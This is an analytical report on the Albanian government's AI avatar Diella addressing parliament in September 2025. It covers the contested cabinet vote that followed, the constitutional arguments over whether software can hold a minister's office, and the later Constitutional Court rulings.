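# Diella's address to Albania's parliament in September 2025 and the opposition's response

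## What happened in parliament on 18 September 2025

Diella, an artificial intelligence system that belongs to the Albanian government, started in January 2025 as a chatbot on the state's public services website. In September, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that it would join his new cabinet as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. On 18 September 2025, when parliament met to approve that cabinet, Rama broke off his speech to play a video in which Diella's avatar, an animated woman, addressed the members. Opposition members banged on their desks and threw things. The debate on the government's plans, which should have run through the night, never took place. After about 25 minutes, the governing party approved the cabinet with 82 votes, and the opposition did not vote.

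The government and the opposition disagree about whether software can hold a minister's office, which side stopped the debate, and whether the speech was only a show to distract from corruption. The order of events is relevant to all three disputes, and press accounts differ on some points.

### The May election and the parties

Albania is a parliamentary republic with 140 members of parliament, who serve four-year terms. Rama leads the Socialist Party, which has won every parliamentary election since 2013. On 11 May 2025 it took 83 seats, up from 74 in 2021. A coalition under the Democratic Party, the main opposition party, won 50 seats, and four smaller parties hold the remaining seven, going by the Associated Press dispatch in Value the Markets' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption*. (The Democrats have 53 seats in Albanian Times' *Albania's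 new parliament to convene first session on September 12*, but its figures for all the parties add up to 143.)

Sali Berisha, a former president and prime minister, leads the Democratic Party. He was under house arrest on corruption charges until November 2024, when he still faced court proceedings, and he has repeatedly denied involvement in corruption. He says Rama is behind the accusations but has offered no evidence, according to ABC News' *Albania's opposition violently interrupt parliament session after lawmaker is sentenced to jail*. Members of his party had also fought among themselves for years. Election observers from the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE) described a leadership crisis that until recently had kept the Democrats from working properly as an opposition.

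The Democrats alleged irregularities in the May election and did not accept the official result, but they took their seats. The final report of the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (ODIHR 2025) gave them some support. It judged the election competitive and professionally run, but found that the contestants "did not enjoy a level playing field". It reported that the Socialists had made widespread use of the state's resources in the campaign and that observers had heard numerous allegations of pressure on public employees. It also noted procedural shortcomings and delays in the count, but found the count orderly in many places.

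The sitting of 18 September was the third confrontation in a week. The opposition came to the September sittings disputing the government's right to be there. Its members blocked the rostrum at the new parliament's first session on 12 September, and they walked out of another sitting over changes to parliament's Rules of Procedure, as Albanian Times' *Parliament approves new structure amid opposition walkout* reported. Parliament adopted those changes on 16 September, but the Constitutional Court of Albania's *Decision no. 18* (2026) repealed them in February 2026 as incompatible with the constitution.

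### Diella before September

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella with Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's language models through its cloud service. The first version answered typed questions on e-Albania, the state's online portal, and directed people to the service they needed. A later version added speech and an avatar, a woman in traditional Albanian dress with the face and voice of the actress Anila Bisha. Semini (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, that Diella had handled about one million digital inquiries and documents by September. Diella took the requests, and the portal's existing systems produced the documents.

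Rama announced a very different job for Diella: managing and awarding public tenders, the contracts for which private companies bid, as a remedy for corruption, according to Cyprus Mail's *Albania's Rama starts fourth term as PM, AI-generated bot addresses parliament* (2025). He promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible". None of this had happened by the day of the sitting. A month later, DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) still described an avatar that greeted users of the portal with simple answers, and found no evidence that it decided anything. President Bajram Begaj's September decree did not list Diella among the ministers, but made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister".

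### The sitting in order

A new Albanian prime minister submits the government programme, a plan for the four-year term, to parliament together with the list of ministers. The September 2025 programme was 59 pages long and had three headings: European Albania, Sustainable Economic Growth and Wellbeing for All. Its main goal was EU membership by 2030, and its promises included 100,000 new jobs, higher pensions and new railways, as Euronews Albania (2025) reported the day before the vote.

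Parliament had allotted each of its 140 members ten minutes to speak, according to Koha's *"Rama IV" Government Formed, Parliament Again Aborted After 25 Minutes*, which draws on the Albanian broadcaster Top Channel. That comes to a little over 23 hours, consistent with the 24-hour debate mentioned in Albanian Times' *Albanian parliament holds short session to approve government program and cabinet*. Debates this long were normal. The debate on Rama's 2017 government took more than 21 hours (Tirana Times (2017) called the vote at the end of it "a mere formality"), and the one in 2021 took 20 hours, according to DW's *Albania approves female-dominated Cabinet* (2021).

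Rama spoke first. According to the text on the Albanian Government's website, he congratulated the new speaker, Niko Peleshi, described the 83 seats as a debt to the voters, and warned the opposition that noise and physical obstruction would reduce the sitting to a vote. He told members that he would not read out the programme, since they all had it and the ministers would each present their own areas. He said most of his address would deal with innovation and artificial intelligence. He then discussed new criminal and civil codes, the use of AI to bring Albanian law into line with EU law, and "AI 4", a unit that was to recruit experts at home and abroad and work under Diella.

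Rama then asked for the floor on Diella's behalf. He argued that the September decree had placed Diella within his own responsibility, so it could address parliament only during his speaking time. He asked the parliamentary staff to let it speak, by video, "before I continue with the presentation of the government's program". Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* quotes the first part of this request in almost the same words, which is some evidence that the published text follows what he said in the chamber.

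By Semini's account, the address lasted three minutes and was shown on two large screens, though bne IntelliNews' *Albanian PM's presentation of AI 'minister' to MPs ends in chaos* (2025) mentions only one. The avatar wore its traditional dress and defended its place in the cabinet against the charge that a minister must be human. Tirana Times' *Albania's Fourth Rama Government Approved Without Debate* (2025) noted that the address was a recording, so the system was not responding to anything in the room. The Agence France-Presse report in The Namibian's *I'm not here to replace people* could not establish how the video was made or where the words came from. Diella may have generated the text, or an official may have written it.

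Opposition members banged on their tables while the video played, according to Vibe 107.6's *AI-generated 'minister' makes debut in Albanian parliament*. Some of them then approached the rostrum where Rama was standing, and guards confronted them. The debate had not yet begun, but foreign ambassadors in the chamber were adjusting their headphones to follow it. Accounts differ on when the disruption started. bne IntelliNews reports that jeers and desk-banging interrupted Rama himself, while Koha and Albanian Times both say the disruption began when Diella came on. The two Albanian-language outlets' version seems more likely, since Rama evidently got through a speech of some length before the video.

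A recess followed, more likely of five minutes than fifteen. Taulant Balla, who leads the Socialist members, had asked for five minutes, and both Koha and Albanian Times give that length. Periskopi's *Amid tensions, programme vote, composition of Albania's new government* gives fifteen, but in a rough machine translation that renders Diella as "Sunday". A fifteen-minute recess would also be hard to fit in. Rama's opening remarks come to roughly 850 words in English, which is six or seven minutes of speaking. Together with three minutes for the video and fifteen for a recess, they would take up the whole 25 minutes and leave no time for the vote.

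When the sitting resumed, Rama stood up to continue and the Democrats' parliamentary leader, Gazment Bardhi, at once headed for the rostrum, according to Scan TV's *The government program is approved with 82 votes in favor*. The speaker, Peleshi, then announced that the opposition was not letting the prime minister speak and that parliament would therefore proceed to the vote, citing the Rules of Procedure. He put the programme and the cabinet to the vote and closed the sitting as soon as he had the result. Tirana Times says the speaker called the vote "immediately" after Diella's appearance, omitting the recess and Rama's second attempt to speak. The more detailed Albanian reports include both events, which matter to the argument over who prevented the debate.

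Members threw notebooks according to Koha, water bottles and copies of the government programme according to Scan TV, and copies of the constitution according to Tirana Times. These accounts are compatible, since more than one person was throwing, but the timing is less certain. Albanian Times places the throwing before the recess, Scan TV around the vote, and European Western Balkans' *Fourth Rama cabinet sworn in* (2025) after the vote, so it may well have happened more than once. Albanian Times names two of those involved, Bardhi and his fellow Democrat Fidel Kreka, against whom the Socialists started disciplinary proceedings.

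The opposition protested inside the chamber and refused to vote. DW reported in October 2025 that opposition members "walked out in protest" moments after the video, but reports from the day itself place them at the rostrum and near the government's seats right up to the vote. Berisha did speak to the press from parliament's courtyard, but he did so after the vote, to condemn it. DW's article appeared four weeks later and gives the sitting only a few lines, so it is a weak reason to set the other accounts aside.

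Albanian Times reports that the proceedings lasted "less than 24 minutes", while Semini, Koha and bne IntelliNews give 25 minutes. The small difference could come from starting the clock at different points.

### The vote

Parliament approved the government programme and cabinet with 82 votes, and the opposition took no part, as Scan TV's *The Assembly approves with 82 votes in favor the Program and composition* reported. All 82 votes came from Socialist members, according to Albanian Times. The party holds 83 seats, and the reports do not explain why one Socialist vote is missing.

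The opposition's absence did not change the result. Rama's 82 votes were eleven more than the 71 needed for a majority of the 140 members. If all 57 members from outside his party had stayed and voted against him, he would still have won by 82 to 57. His earlier governments were approved by similar margins with the opposition voting, 78 to 51 in 2017 and 77 to 53 in 2021. The opposition had no prospect of blocking the cabinet through a longer debate, so the Socialists did not need a short sitting to get it approved.

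The members lost the chance to debate the programme. Each minister would have had to present a part of it, and each member would have had ten minutes to respond. Tirana Times wrote that no government programme had passed without deliberation since the fall of communism.

Within minutes of the vote, the Democratic members held an urgent meeting and decided to seek Peleshi's dismissal, though they lacked the votes for it. They demanded a repeat of the sitting and called on the president not to let the cabinet take its oath. The ministers took the oath before the president the next day, 19 September, and the government entered office. European Western Balkans counted 17 members in the government, while DW had counted 16 in the president's decree, which does not list Diella. The extra member could be Rama or Diella.

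## Whether an AI system could be a minister and address parliament

Diella's address was mostly a reply to the charge that its appointment was unconstitutional. It opened with the question of whether a country can have a non-human minister, according to the machine translation in Periskopi's *Diella talks in the vault*. Whether a person or an AI wrote it, the address was the fullest defence of a non-human minister that parliament heard that day.

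### The argument of the speech

The quotations in the press fit together into an argument of four steps:

1. The constitution is about institutions that serve the people. In Semini's translation, it "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" but of duties, accountability, transparency and service without discrimination.
2. Those are the measures by which people should judge every minister, in Koha's version.
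3. Diella embodies these values as strictly as any human colleague, and perhaps more so.
4. A minister therefore does not have to be human. "I may not be human, but I am constitutional" is how DW quotes the conclusion.

The weak point in this argument is that the standards for judging a minister do not determine who may become one. A 17-year-old might be more diligent and honest than anyone in the cabinet and would still be too young for the post.

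The third step also treats accountability as a virtue that software could display, like politeness. But a minister is accountable only if members of parliament can question them, the prime minister can propose their dismissal, and a prosecutor can bring charges if necessary. It is hard to see how these checks would apply to Diella, as distinct from the people who run it.

According to Dawn's *‘Minister’ generated by AI addresses Albania’s legislature* (2025), the speech's reply to the accusation was that the real danger to constitutions had never come from machines but from the inhumane decisions of people in power. This is fair enough as history, but it does not support Diella's claim to office. Rama is in power and is responsible for Diella, so if he used it to do something inhumane, that too would be a decision by a person in power.

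"True I have no citizenship, but I have no personal ambition or interests either," the avatar said, according to Semini. The lack of ambition is meant as an advantage over human politicians, though the people who build and instruct the system may have ambitions of their own. Admitting that it has no citizenship weakens the case that it can be a minister, because eligibility for the cabinet depends on citizenship.

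The avatar also said that the word "unconstitutional" had hurt it, on behalf of the citizens it had served, and gave figures for that service. Koha's English text has "072 thousand" interactions and 36,000 digitally stamped documents. The first number has a wrong or missing digit. The original was most likely 972,000, since adding the 36,000 documents gives 1,008,000, close to Semini's total of about one million. 1,072,000 is possible but fits less well. Neither number would settle the constitutional question, since clerks at public offices also handle requests without being ministers.

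### What the constitution requires

Constitute Project's *Albania 1998 (rev. 2012)* (1998) gives the constitution in English as it stood in 2012. Articles 95 to 103 cover the cabinet, formally called the Council of Ministers. None of them mentions software or contains the phrase "natural person".

DW reported that Article 100 requires every member of the cabinet to be a natural person. That is the wrong article. Article 100 describes how the cabinet works: it sets the state's general policies, takes decisions on the proposal of the prime minister or a minister, and meets behind closed doors. Its acts are valid once the prime minister and the proposing minister have signed them. The rule on eligibility is in Article 103:

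> "Anyone who is eligible to be a deputy may be appointed a minister."

Deputies are the members of parliament. Article 45 gives the right to vote and to be elected to "every citizen who has reached the age of 18". Together, the two articles require a minister to be an adult citizen, so DW was right about the substance.

Article 103 would have no purpose if it said who may become a minister without excluding anyone else. A defender of Diella could argue for that reading on the grounds that the drafters would have excluded others explicitly, as they did in Article 86, under which "only an Albanian citizen by birth" can become president. But the constitution would then set no conditions for ministers, and a prime minister could propose a child.

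The opposition had more than eligibility on its side. Its best case is that nearly every rule about ministers assumes a human being:

- Ministers take an oath before the president before they enter office (Article 99).
- A minister directs a field of government "under his responsibility" and issues orders (Article 102).
- Ministers have the immunity of a member of parliament, which protects them from arrest and searches (Articles 73 and 103).
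- They must answer members' questions within three weeks (Article 80).

Software could produce the words of an oath or answer a question, but it could not be bound by the oath, lose anything by breaking it, or be arrested. The lawyer Sokol Hazizaj told DW that the constitutional meaning of "minister" was "inseparable from a physical person" and from the responsibilities of the role. Bardhi, for the Democrats, wrote on Facebook that the "prime minister's buffoonery" could not be turned into legal acts of the state, as The Denver Gazette (2025) reported.

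This case seems to exclude Diella from the office, whatever its abilities, but it leaves open whether anyone had legally tried to appoint Diella.

### The September decree

Press reports often treat two September 2025 decrees as one. Decree no. 331, of 12 September, appointed Rama as prime minister, and decree no. 333, of 15 September, appointed the cabinet. Both numbers are in the court announcement printed in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026).

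Article 2, which made Rama responsible for Diella, is in the decree of 12 September, as Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* explained. DW wrongly placed it in the cabinet decree. Translations differ on whether Rama was to set up a "Virtual Minister of Artificial Intelligence" (AI World) or a "Ministry" (Euronews Albania). The cabinet decree did not list Diella among the ministers, but it did contain a sentence about Diella, apparently attached to Rama's own entry.

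When journalists asked President Begaj on 12 September whether the arrangement violated the constitution, he stopped short of describing Diella's role as a ministerial post, according to the Associated Press report in CP24's *Albania’s leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). His office then sent the media a written answer, which Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?* published. The answer described Article 2 as giving the prime minister "a specific function", on the proposal of the party that had won the election. It also said that the prime minister met the conditions of Articles 102 and 103. Rama did meet them, but nobody had doubted his eligibility. The answer makes sense only if Rama was receiving a post and Diella was a task that came with it.

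In the speech on the Albanian Government's website, Rama called Diella "the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence" and a member of the new cabinet. A moment later he said that the decree had made it "part of my responsibility". These descriptions conflict in law, because under Article 102 a minister is responsible for his own field. If Rama is responsible for everything Diella does, then Diella has no field of its own and is closer to a project of the prime minister's office.

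Albania's Constitutional Court has held that the prime minister, parliament and the president share responsibility for appointing ministers, and that each must assess the candidate within its own powers. The case arose after President Ilir Meta refused in January 2019 to appoint Rama's nominee for foreign minister, Gent Cakaj, over security concerns. Meta argued among other things that Cakaj's background check had been suspiciously fast. Rama challenged the refusal, and the court sided with Meta, as Exit News' *Constitutional Court Upholds President’s Refusal to Appoint Foreign Minister* reported.

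The opposition could cite the Cakaj ruling to argue that President Begaj had a duty to check what he was signing and could have refused. The government could cite it as further evidence that no appointment took place, because nobody put Diella through the checks that a candidate must pass. The government's reading matches the decrees better, but the opposition's is still a reasonable criticism of Begaj, who let the words "virtual minister" into an official act and then would not say what they meant.

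### What parliament approved and whom it heard

The vote on 18 September did not make Diella a minister. Parliament approved the cabinet's programme and composition under Article 97 and reviewed the decree on the ministers under Article 98. With 82 votes, it therefore approved the people on Begaj's list and, at most, the sentence that gave Rama responsibility for Diella.

The swearing-in the next day also suggests that Diella was not a minister. According to the Albanian Government's account, the new ministers took the oath with a hand on the constitution. The account lists seventeen members, Rama and the sixteen ministers, so the seventeenth member in some press counts is Rama. Diella appears only in Rama's entry, as something for which he "assumes responsibility". No oath by Diella is recorded, and a minister cannot take office without one.

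Article 80 gives any member of the cabinet the right to attend parliament and to speak on request. Rama did not invoke this right for Diella, but gave it part of his own speaking time. The new ministers had not yet taken their oaths either, but they were due to speak for themselves later in the sitting, while Diella had no slot of its own. By making this request, Rama in effect admitted that Diella was not one of the ministers for the purposes of the sitting.

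Diella's address is most plainly described as a video that Prime Minister Rama played during his own speech. An AI system did not exercise a minister's right to speak in parliament that day. The constitution does not forbid playing a video, and it leaves the conduct of sittings to parliament's own rules. Diella did not have to hold any office for Rama to play it. He could have shown a recording of a schoolchild on the same basis, and he would have been answerable for its contents. Members were right to find the video odd, since Rama had introduced it as a colleague.

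Two weeks after the announcement, Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, wrote in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that Diella was "not really part of the government" and compared it with earlier attempts to bring AI into politics. A lawyer in northern England stood for parliament as an "AI-powered" candidate and won 99 of 36,000 votes, and a man who ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, on a similar idea won 327 of 11,500. In both cases the candidate was a human being. Romania's government presented an "AI councilor" called Ion in March 2023, in a supposedly live dialogue with the prime minister that later turned out to have been staged. Diella had a grander title, but a human being held the legal position in its case too.

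### The challenge in the Constitutional Court

The Democrats challenged the decrees in court. Berisha had announced the challenge before the sitting and called Begaj's act a serious violation of the constitution, Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional* reported. Thirty-nine Democratic members signed the application, more than the 28, or one-fifth of parliament, that the constitution requires.

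They asked the court to repeal Article 2 of the first decree and the sentence about Diella in the second. According to the court's summary in Epoka e Re, they argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or the law. They said this encroached on the powers of other institutions and bypassed the safeguards for appointing a minister. Article 94 supports the argument somewhat, since it limits the president to powers that the constitution expressly provides or that laws grant in line with it.

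The judges considered the case on the documents on 26 May 2026 and rejected the application by a majority on 8 October. They began with a general statement that favours the opposition. The use of AI, they held, cannot alter the constitutional order of public powers and accountability, and a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace those powers. They then examined three grounds on which they might have reviewed the decrees, and found that none applied:

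- **Review of general rules.** The court can strike down acts that lay down general rules. It found that the wording about Diella could have a legal effect on Rama individually, but created no new powers or structures and was not a general rule.
- **Disputes over powers.** The court can settle conflicts between state institutions. The 39 members were not a party to such a conflict, and the decrees did not directly harm them, so they had no standing on this ground.
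- **Eligibility of officials.** The court can examine whether a minister is eligible. Whatever terms the decrees used, it found no actual constitutional official whose eligibility it could examine.

The full reasons followed on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes them at length. The court described the "virtual minister" as an AI program, not a natural person with legal capacity, so it had no rights of its own and the rules on eligibility and incompatible offices did not apply to it. The judges also found that Diella was not a ministry, since it had no organisational structure, assets of its own or independent legal responsibility. They described it as a tool for processing data in public procurement.

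Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reported that the Democrats lost and the decrees stay in force. However, the court agreed with the Democrats' position since September 2025 that Diella is not a minister. It upheld the decrees because they had not made Diella a minister, although Rama had told parliament that they had.

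The Democrats could fairly call part of this reasoning circular. They objected that Diella had received a minister's title without being able to meet the conditions for a minister, and the court replied that the conditions do not apply to Diella because it is not a person. That reply works only if the title has no legal effect. The majority thought it had none, so Rama can keep using it.

The ruling would constrain him more if Diella ever receives real decisions to make. If a tool cannot take over public powers, an official would presumably still have to hold the power to award a contract and answer for the result. The court had no such case before it and made only a general statement, without specifying how closely an official would have to check the system's work. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, went further than the majority even on the existing decrees, holding that the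 provisions were incompatible with the constitution and that the court should have repealed them.

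## Who prevented the debate on the government's programme

The debate of 18 September did not take place because opposition members stopped Rama from finishing his presentation and Speaker Niko Peleshi then went straight to the vote. The opposition blames Peleshi's decision, while the government blames the opposition's disruption.

### The government's account

Rama warned the opposition before anyone had disrupted his speech. According to the text on the Albanian Government's website, he promised the opposition "as much time as you wish" if its members did not use their bodies, hands and feet as arguments or bang on tables. Otherwise, he said, the Socialists would stay only long enough to vote.

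He had a recent reason for the warning. At the new parliament's first session on 12 September, Berisha asked to speak on a point of procedure and then blocked the sitting with Bardhi, Flamur Noka and other Democrats, according to Periskopi's *Berisha blocked the Parliament's session, Rama asks Secretary-Builded with AI* (2025). The Socialists voted alone to set up the commission that checks members' credentials. The opposition had also used the tactic before this parliament. Periskopi's *Opposition throws eggs at Balla and Parliament Secretary* describes a February 2024 sitting that lasted about 20 minutes because the opposition was preventing discussion as part of a campaign of civil disobedience.

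Rama presented the quick vote as a policy for the whole term. Albanian Times quotes him as saying that the majority would "go directly to the vote and close the plenary session" whenever the opposition blocked proceedings. After the sitting he wrote on Facebook that elected members must be able to debate without obstruction. He added that voters had given his party 83 seats to set a limit on people who use "hands, legs, body as argument", in Periskopi's machine translation.

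The government has a point, because parliament cannot debate while some members occupy the rostrum, and a majority that always waits for them to leave gives a minority a veto. But in his warning Rama also assumed that the majority may cancel a debate as a penalty, and that penalty affected every member. The reports name only Democrats among those who blocked the rostrum or threw things, yet the Socialists and the seven members from smaller parties also lost their speaking time.

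### The opposition's account

The Democrats wrote to the foreign diplomats in Tirana, calling the session "unprecedented and unconstitutional". They said the majority had deliberately obstructed debate and turned parliament into "an extension of the Council of Ministers", Tirana Times reported.

*Open letter from a concerned German journalist* (2025), an unsigned text that the Albanian news site Syri published on the afternoon of the sitting, argues that Rama provoked the opposition on purpose so that Berisha could not give a long, critical speech while the diplomatic corps was in the chamber. Citing Article 97 of the constitution and Article 110 of parliament's Rules of Procedure, the letter says the sitting violated the spirit of the constitution but concedes that it was not a clear formal breach.

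An anonymous writer's guess at Rama's motives is weak evidence. The legal references are more useful because readers can check the texts to determine whether members of parliament had a right to a debate.

### What the rules require

Article 97 gives a new prime minister ten days to submit the programme and the cabinet to parliament for approval. It does not mention a debate, so the letter was right to concede the constitutional point. The Rules of Procedure go further. In Kuvendi i Shqipërisë's *Rregullorja e Kuvendit të Republikës së Shqipërisë* (2013), parliament's own edition of the rules, Article 110 sets out this order:

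1. The prime minister presents the programme and the cabinet.
2. Every member and every parliamentary group may put questions to the prime minister.
3. After the answers, the speaker opens the debate. The leaders of the groups speak towards the end, and the prime minister may then reply for up to ten minutes.
4. Parliament votes.

On 18 September parliament completed only part of the first step before skipping to the fourth. Article 110 does not make questions and debate depend on good behaviour. Rama was therefore setting conditions on an offer of something the opposition was already largely entitled to.

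Article 48 allows each speaker 20 minutes in this debate, twice the usual limit, so it could last almost 47 hours if all 140 members used their full time. The schedule gave each member only ten minutes. The 57 members from outside the Socialist Party could still have had nine and a half hours on public television, which Article 108 requires to broadcast the whole proceeding.

Peleshi said that he was acting on the basis of the rules, but he cited no article in the words that Scan TV quotes. The rules on disorder gave him several options:

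- A member who occupies the rostrum for more than two minutes receives a reprimand, and exclusion follows if the member stays for more than another minute (Article 64).
- The speaker can exclude a member for the day and have parliament's security service remove anyone who refuses to leave (Article 65).
- The speaker can suspend the sitting or close it. If it closes, parliament meets again the next day with the same agenda, unless that is a day off (Article 66).

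None of these articles allows a vote in place of the debate. The sitting was on a Thursday, so parliament could have met again on Friday, three days before the constitutional deadline. Article 52 also permits a recess of up to an hour, but Peleshi allowed about five minutes.

The majority's best legal defence would be Article 49, which lets parliament vote on procedural requests, including requests to interrupt a discussion. Peleshi's statement that "the Assembly decides to proceed to the vote" could refer to such a decision. But Article 49 also allows one member to speak for the request and one against, and requires a show of hands. The reports mention neither the speeches nor a show of hands. The power to interrupt a discussion also probably does not include the power to skip one that has not started.

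Parliament has amended its rules since 2013. For example, the 2013 text allows exclusions of up to ten days, but by December 2025 parliament was imposing 30-day exclusions. Article 110 appears to have stayed much the same, since the open letter describes it in similar terms and parliament had planned a long debate before the vote. Unless an amendment changed that article, the vote broke the rules. Article 61 declares such a vote invalid and requires an immediate repeat, which gave the Democrats some basis for demanding a new sitting. But the speaker has to order the repeat, and Peleshi was unlikely to annul a vote he had just called.

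### Whether Rama provoked the protest

Rama knew that Diella would cause trouble. He said in his speech that he regretted the opposition to it, but he still played the video before presenting the programme, which gave his opponents a new reason to protest. Six days earlier, on 12 September, he had joked about the opposition's blockades in a post on X. He wrote that Diella had watched the opening session and advised him, in Periskopi's rough translation, never to hinder an opponent who is making a mistake.

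The post suggests that Rama thought the blockades hurt the Democrats more than they hurt him, but not that he planned the next blockade. The Democrats had blocked the first session without any video to provoke them. Parliament had also set aside a full day for the debate. Rama probably expected a protest and may have welcomed it, but there is no direct evidence that he played the video to cancel the debate.

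Provocation also explains the second interruption less well than the first, because the video was over by the time Bardhi headed for the rostrum. The reports do not establish what he wanted. He may have meant to raise a point of procedure, for which the rules give members the floor at once, but even then he needed the speaker's permission to talk.

Some analysts thought the protest had backfired, according to Albanian Times' *Democratic Party demands parliamentary debate on government program*. It stopped the Democrats from giving their own view of the programme in parliament, while Rama had already promoted his during the election campaign. They seem to be right. Berisha ended up in parliament's courtyard, where he accused the government of "the execution of the Constitution" and made accusations against each of the new ministers. If his party had sat through Diella's three-minute video,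 he could have made at least some of them in the chamber, in front of the ministers and the ambassadors.

The opposition is responsible for interrupting the presentation, and the majority for preventing the debate. The disorder justified removing members or stopping for the day, but not holding a vote within minutes when the majority had the whole next day available.

### The lack of precedent and the EU's reaction

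Obstruction was common in the Albanian parliament, but approving a government without a debate was new. *Cancel Parliament* (2025), an editorial in Tirana Times, compared the sitting with the communist-era parliament, which met twice a year to approve whatever the party had decided. It argued that since 1990 the government had always had to listen to its opponents, even during the most bitter conflicts.

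That comparison is fair about the missing debate, but the editorial overstates its case. It says the opposition was denied the chance to speak and leaves out that opposition members had stopped Rama from speaking. It also wrongly says the Socialists have enough seats to amend the constitution. An amendment needs two-thirds of all members, or 94 votes, eleven more than the Socialists have.

The European Union's Delegation in Tirana, which serves as its embassy, called it regrettable that the public had missed a full debate, according to Tirana Times. The Delegation reportedly added that parliament must be a forum for transparent and constructive discussion, particularly during the accession talks. The newspaper paraphrased the statement, so the original may have been milder or sharper. Tirana Times also complained in the same article that Western diplomats had stayed silent about the crisis,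 which is hard to reconcile with the Delegation's public expression of regret.

The Delegation's message to the new cabinet is better documented, as Albanian Times' *EU Delegation congratulates Edi Rama and new cabinet, urges continued reform efforts* quotes it from Facebook. The Delegation congratulated Rama and the ministers on taking office and said Albania could close accession negotiations by the end of 2027 if it carried out reforms through "transparent and inclusive processes". The quoted message does not mention the sitting.

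The two statements are compatible, since an embassy can regret how parliament approved a government and still congratulate that government. The word "inclusive" may have been a polite reminder of what had happened. But the congratulations still referred to the 2027 target and included no specific demand about the missing debate, such as a new sitting. If the Democrats had hoped that their letter to the diplomats would bring outside pressure for a new sitting, they got very little.

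The European Commission was more critical in its 2025 report on Albania, finding that parliament had exercised its powers "in a partially effective manner", as quoted in a later opposition letter published in BalkanWeb's *We were left out of the integration process*. In the letter, the opposition also complained that the majority had put draft laws to the vote without debate at a considerable number of sittings. This is the opposition's own count, but it fits the policy Rama announced in September.

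### What the opposition's steps achieved

The appeal to President Begaj failed within a day, when the ministers took their oaths. A motion to dismiss the speaker requires 28 signatures, which the Democrats could easily collect. It then goes to parliament's legislation council and to a full sitting chaired by a deputy speaker from the majority. Without Socialist votes, the motion against Peleshi could do little more than put his conduct on the agenda.

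The Democrats formally requested a motion with debate on the programme's priorities and the influence of organised crime on public life. Albanian Times reported that parliament was expected to consider the request at its next scheduled sitting, on a date the speaker would set. The debate could have given the Democrats some of the speaking time they had lost, but the cabinet was already in office.

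The Socialists, for their part, pursued Bardhi and Fidel Kreka. Thirty members signed a request to convene parliament's ethics secretariat over the objects thrown towards the cabinet. It is not clear how that case ended. Both men later received penalties over other sittings, which are easy to confuse with it:

- In October 2025 the majority excluded Bardhi from a sitting. He claimed that it had planned this in advance to avoid debate, and pointed to a message that Taulant Balla had sent to the wrong chat group, according to Vox News' *Bardhi "reveals" the messages* (2025). By Bardhi's own description, the message told officials to get Socialist members into the hall, which is consistent with a plan but does not prove one.
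- In December 2025 the ethics secretariat excluded Kreka and five other Democrats for 30 days over the sitting of 18 December. Parliament's bureau upheld the penalties in January 2026, but Tirana's administrative court later annulled them, as BalkanWeb's *The administration repeals disciplinary measures for PD deputies* reported. The court had already annulled penalties against opposition members once before, in November 2024.

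### The ruling on the rule changes of 16 September

The opposition's clearest legal victory concerned the sitting of 16 September, two days before Diella's address, when the Socialists changed the Rules of Procedure with 79 votes to raise the number of standing committees from eight to eleven. Balla argued that there was "no time to lose" with the EU negotiations under way, and the Socialists pointed out that the Democrats had themselves requested fast-track rule changes in 2017. Bardhi objected that the head of the government was dictating parliament's structure, Albanian Times reported.

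At least one-fifth of the members, represented by Bardhi and the lawyer Marash Logu, challenged the changes in the Constitutional Court of Albania, which heard the case on 10 February 2026. In Decision no. 18, of 23 February, its eight judges unanimously repealed the changes, with effect 30 days after the decision's publication in the Official Gazette.

The applicants complained that the whole process had taken only an hour and left members no chance to make proposals. Parliament replied that it had followed the rules as far as the urgency allowed. Alfa Press' *Constitutional Court annuls the Assembly's decision to change the number of committees* (2026) reports that the judges faulted both how parliament had convened the sitting and the procedure it had used to adopt the changes. These breaches had restricted members' freedom of expression, and with it the principle of representative democracy.

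Decision no. 18 repeals only the rule changes. It does not rule on the sitting of 18 September, and the cabinet's approval stands. The Democrats' other case, about Diella, challenged the president's decrees, not the vote in parliament.

The reasoning still supports the opposition's argument. If rushing a change to the committees can violate members' freedom of expression, skipping the debate on a whole government probably can too. The government could answer that the Democrats walked out on 16 September but physically stopped the proceedings on 18 September, so they were responsible for the second loss. A court would have to decide how much that matters, and whether the speaker should have tried the penalties in the rules first.

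Parliament received a new draft of rule changes on 2 March 2026, a week after the decision. The Institute for Political Studies (ISP), a research organisation in Tirana, criticised the draft in its *Opinion mbi ndryshimet ne rregulloren e Kuvendit* (2026) for serving parliament's day-to-day needs without a long-term plan for a more open institution. In a joint statement of 13 March, ISP's *Deklaratë e përbashkët mbi projektvendimin për ndryshime në Rregulloren e Kuvendit* (2026), civil society groups welcomed the aim of a more efficient parliament but asked parliament not to weaken parliamentary scrutiny and public consultation when it fast-tracks laws for EU membership.

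## Whether the speech was propaganda and a cover for corruption

Critics also said that Diella's speech was a publicity stunt, that it drew attention away from the government's programme and the disputed election, and that Diella would help the government hide the theft of public money. They often made these accusations together, but the third is much more serious than the first and needs different evidence.

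### What the critics alleged

Bardhi called Diella "a propaganda fantasy" and "a virtual façade to hide this government's gigantic daily thefts". His fellow Democrat Flamur Noka wrote on Facebook that Rama was trying to "steal taxpayers' money without being held legally responsible", bne IntelliNews reported. Noka also called Rama the most attention-seeking prime minister the world had known. After the vote, Berisha extended the criticism to the whole cabinet.

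Artan Fuga, a professor of communications and member of Albania's Academy of Sciences, made the charge of distraction most clearly. He told DW that Rama had used AI "to create a second center of attention". Fuga argued that the opposition ended up debating an avatar when it should have been debating the government's legitimacy or its programme.

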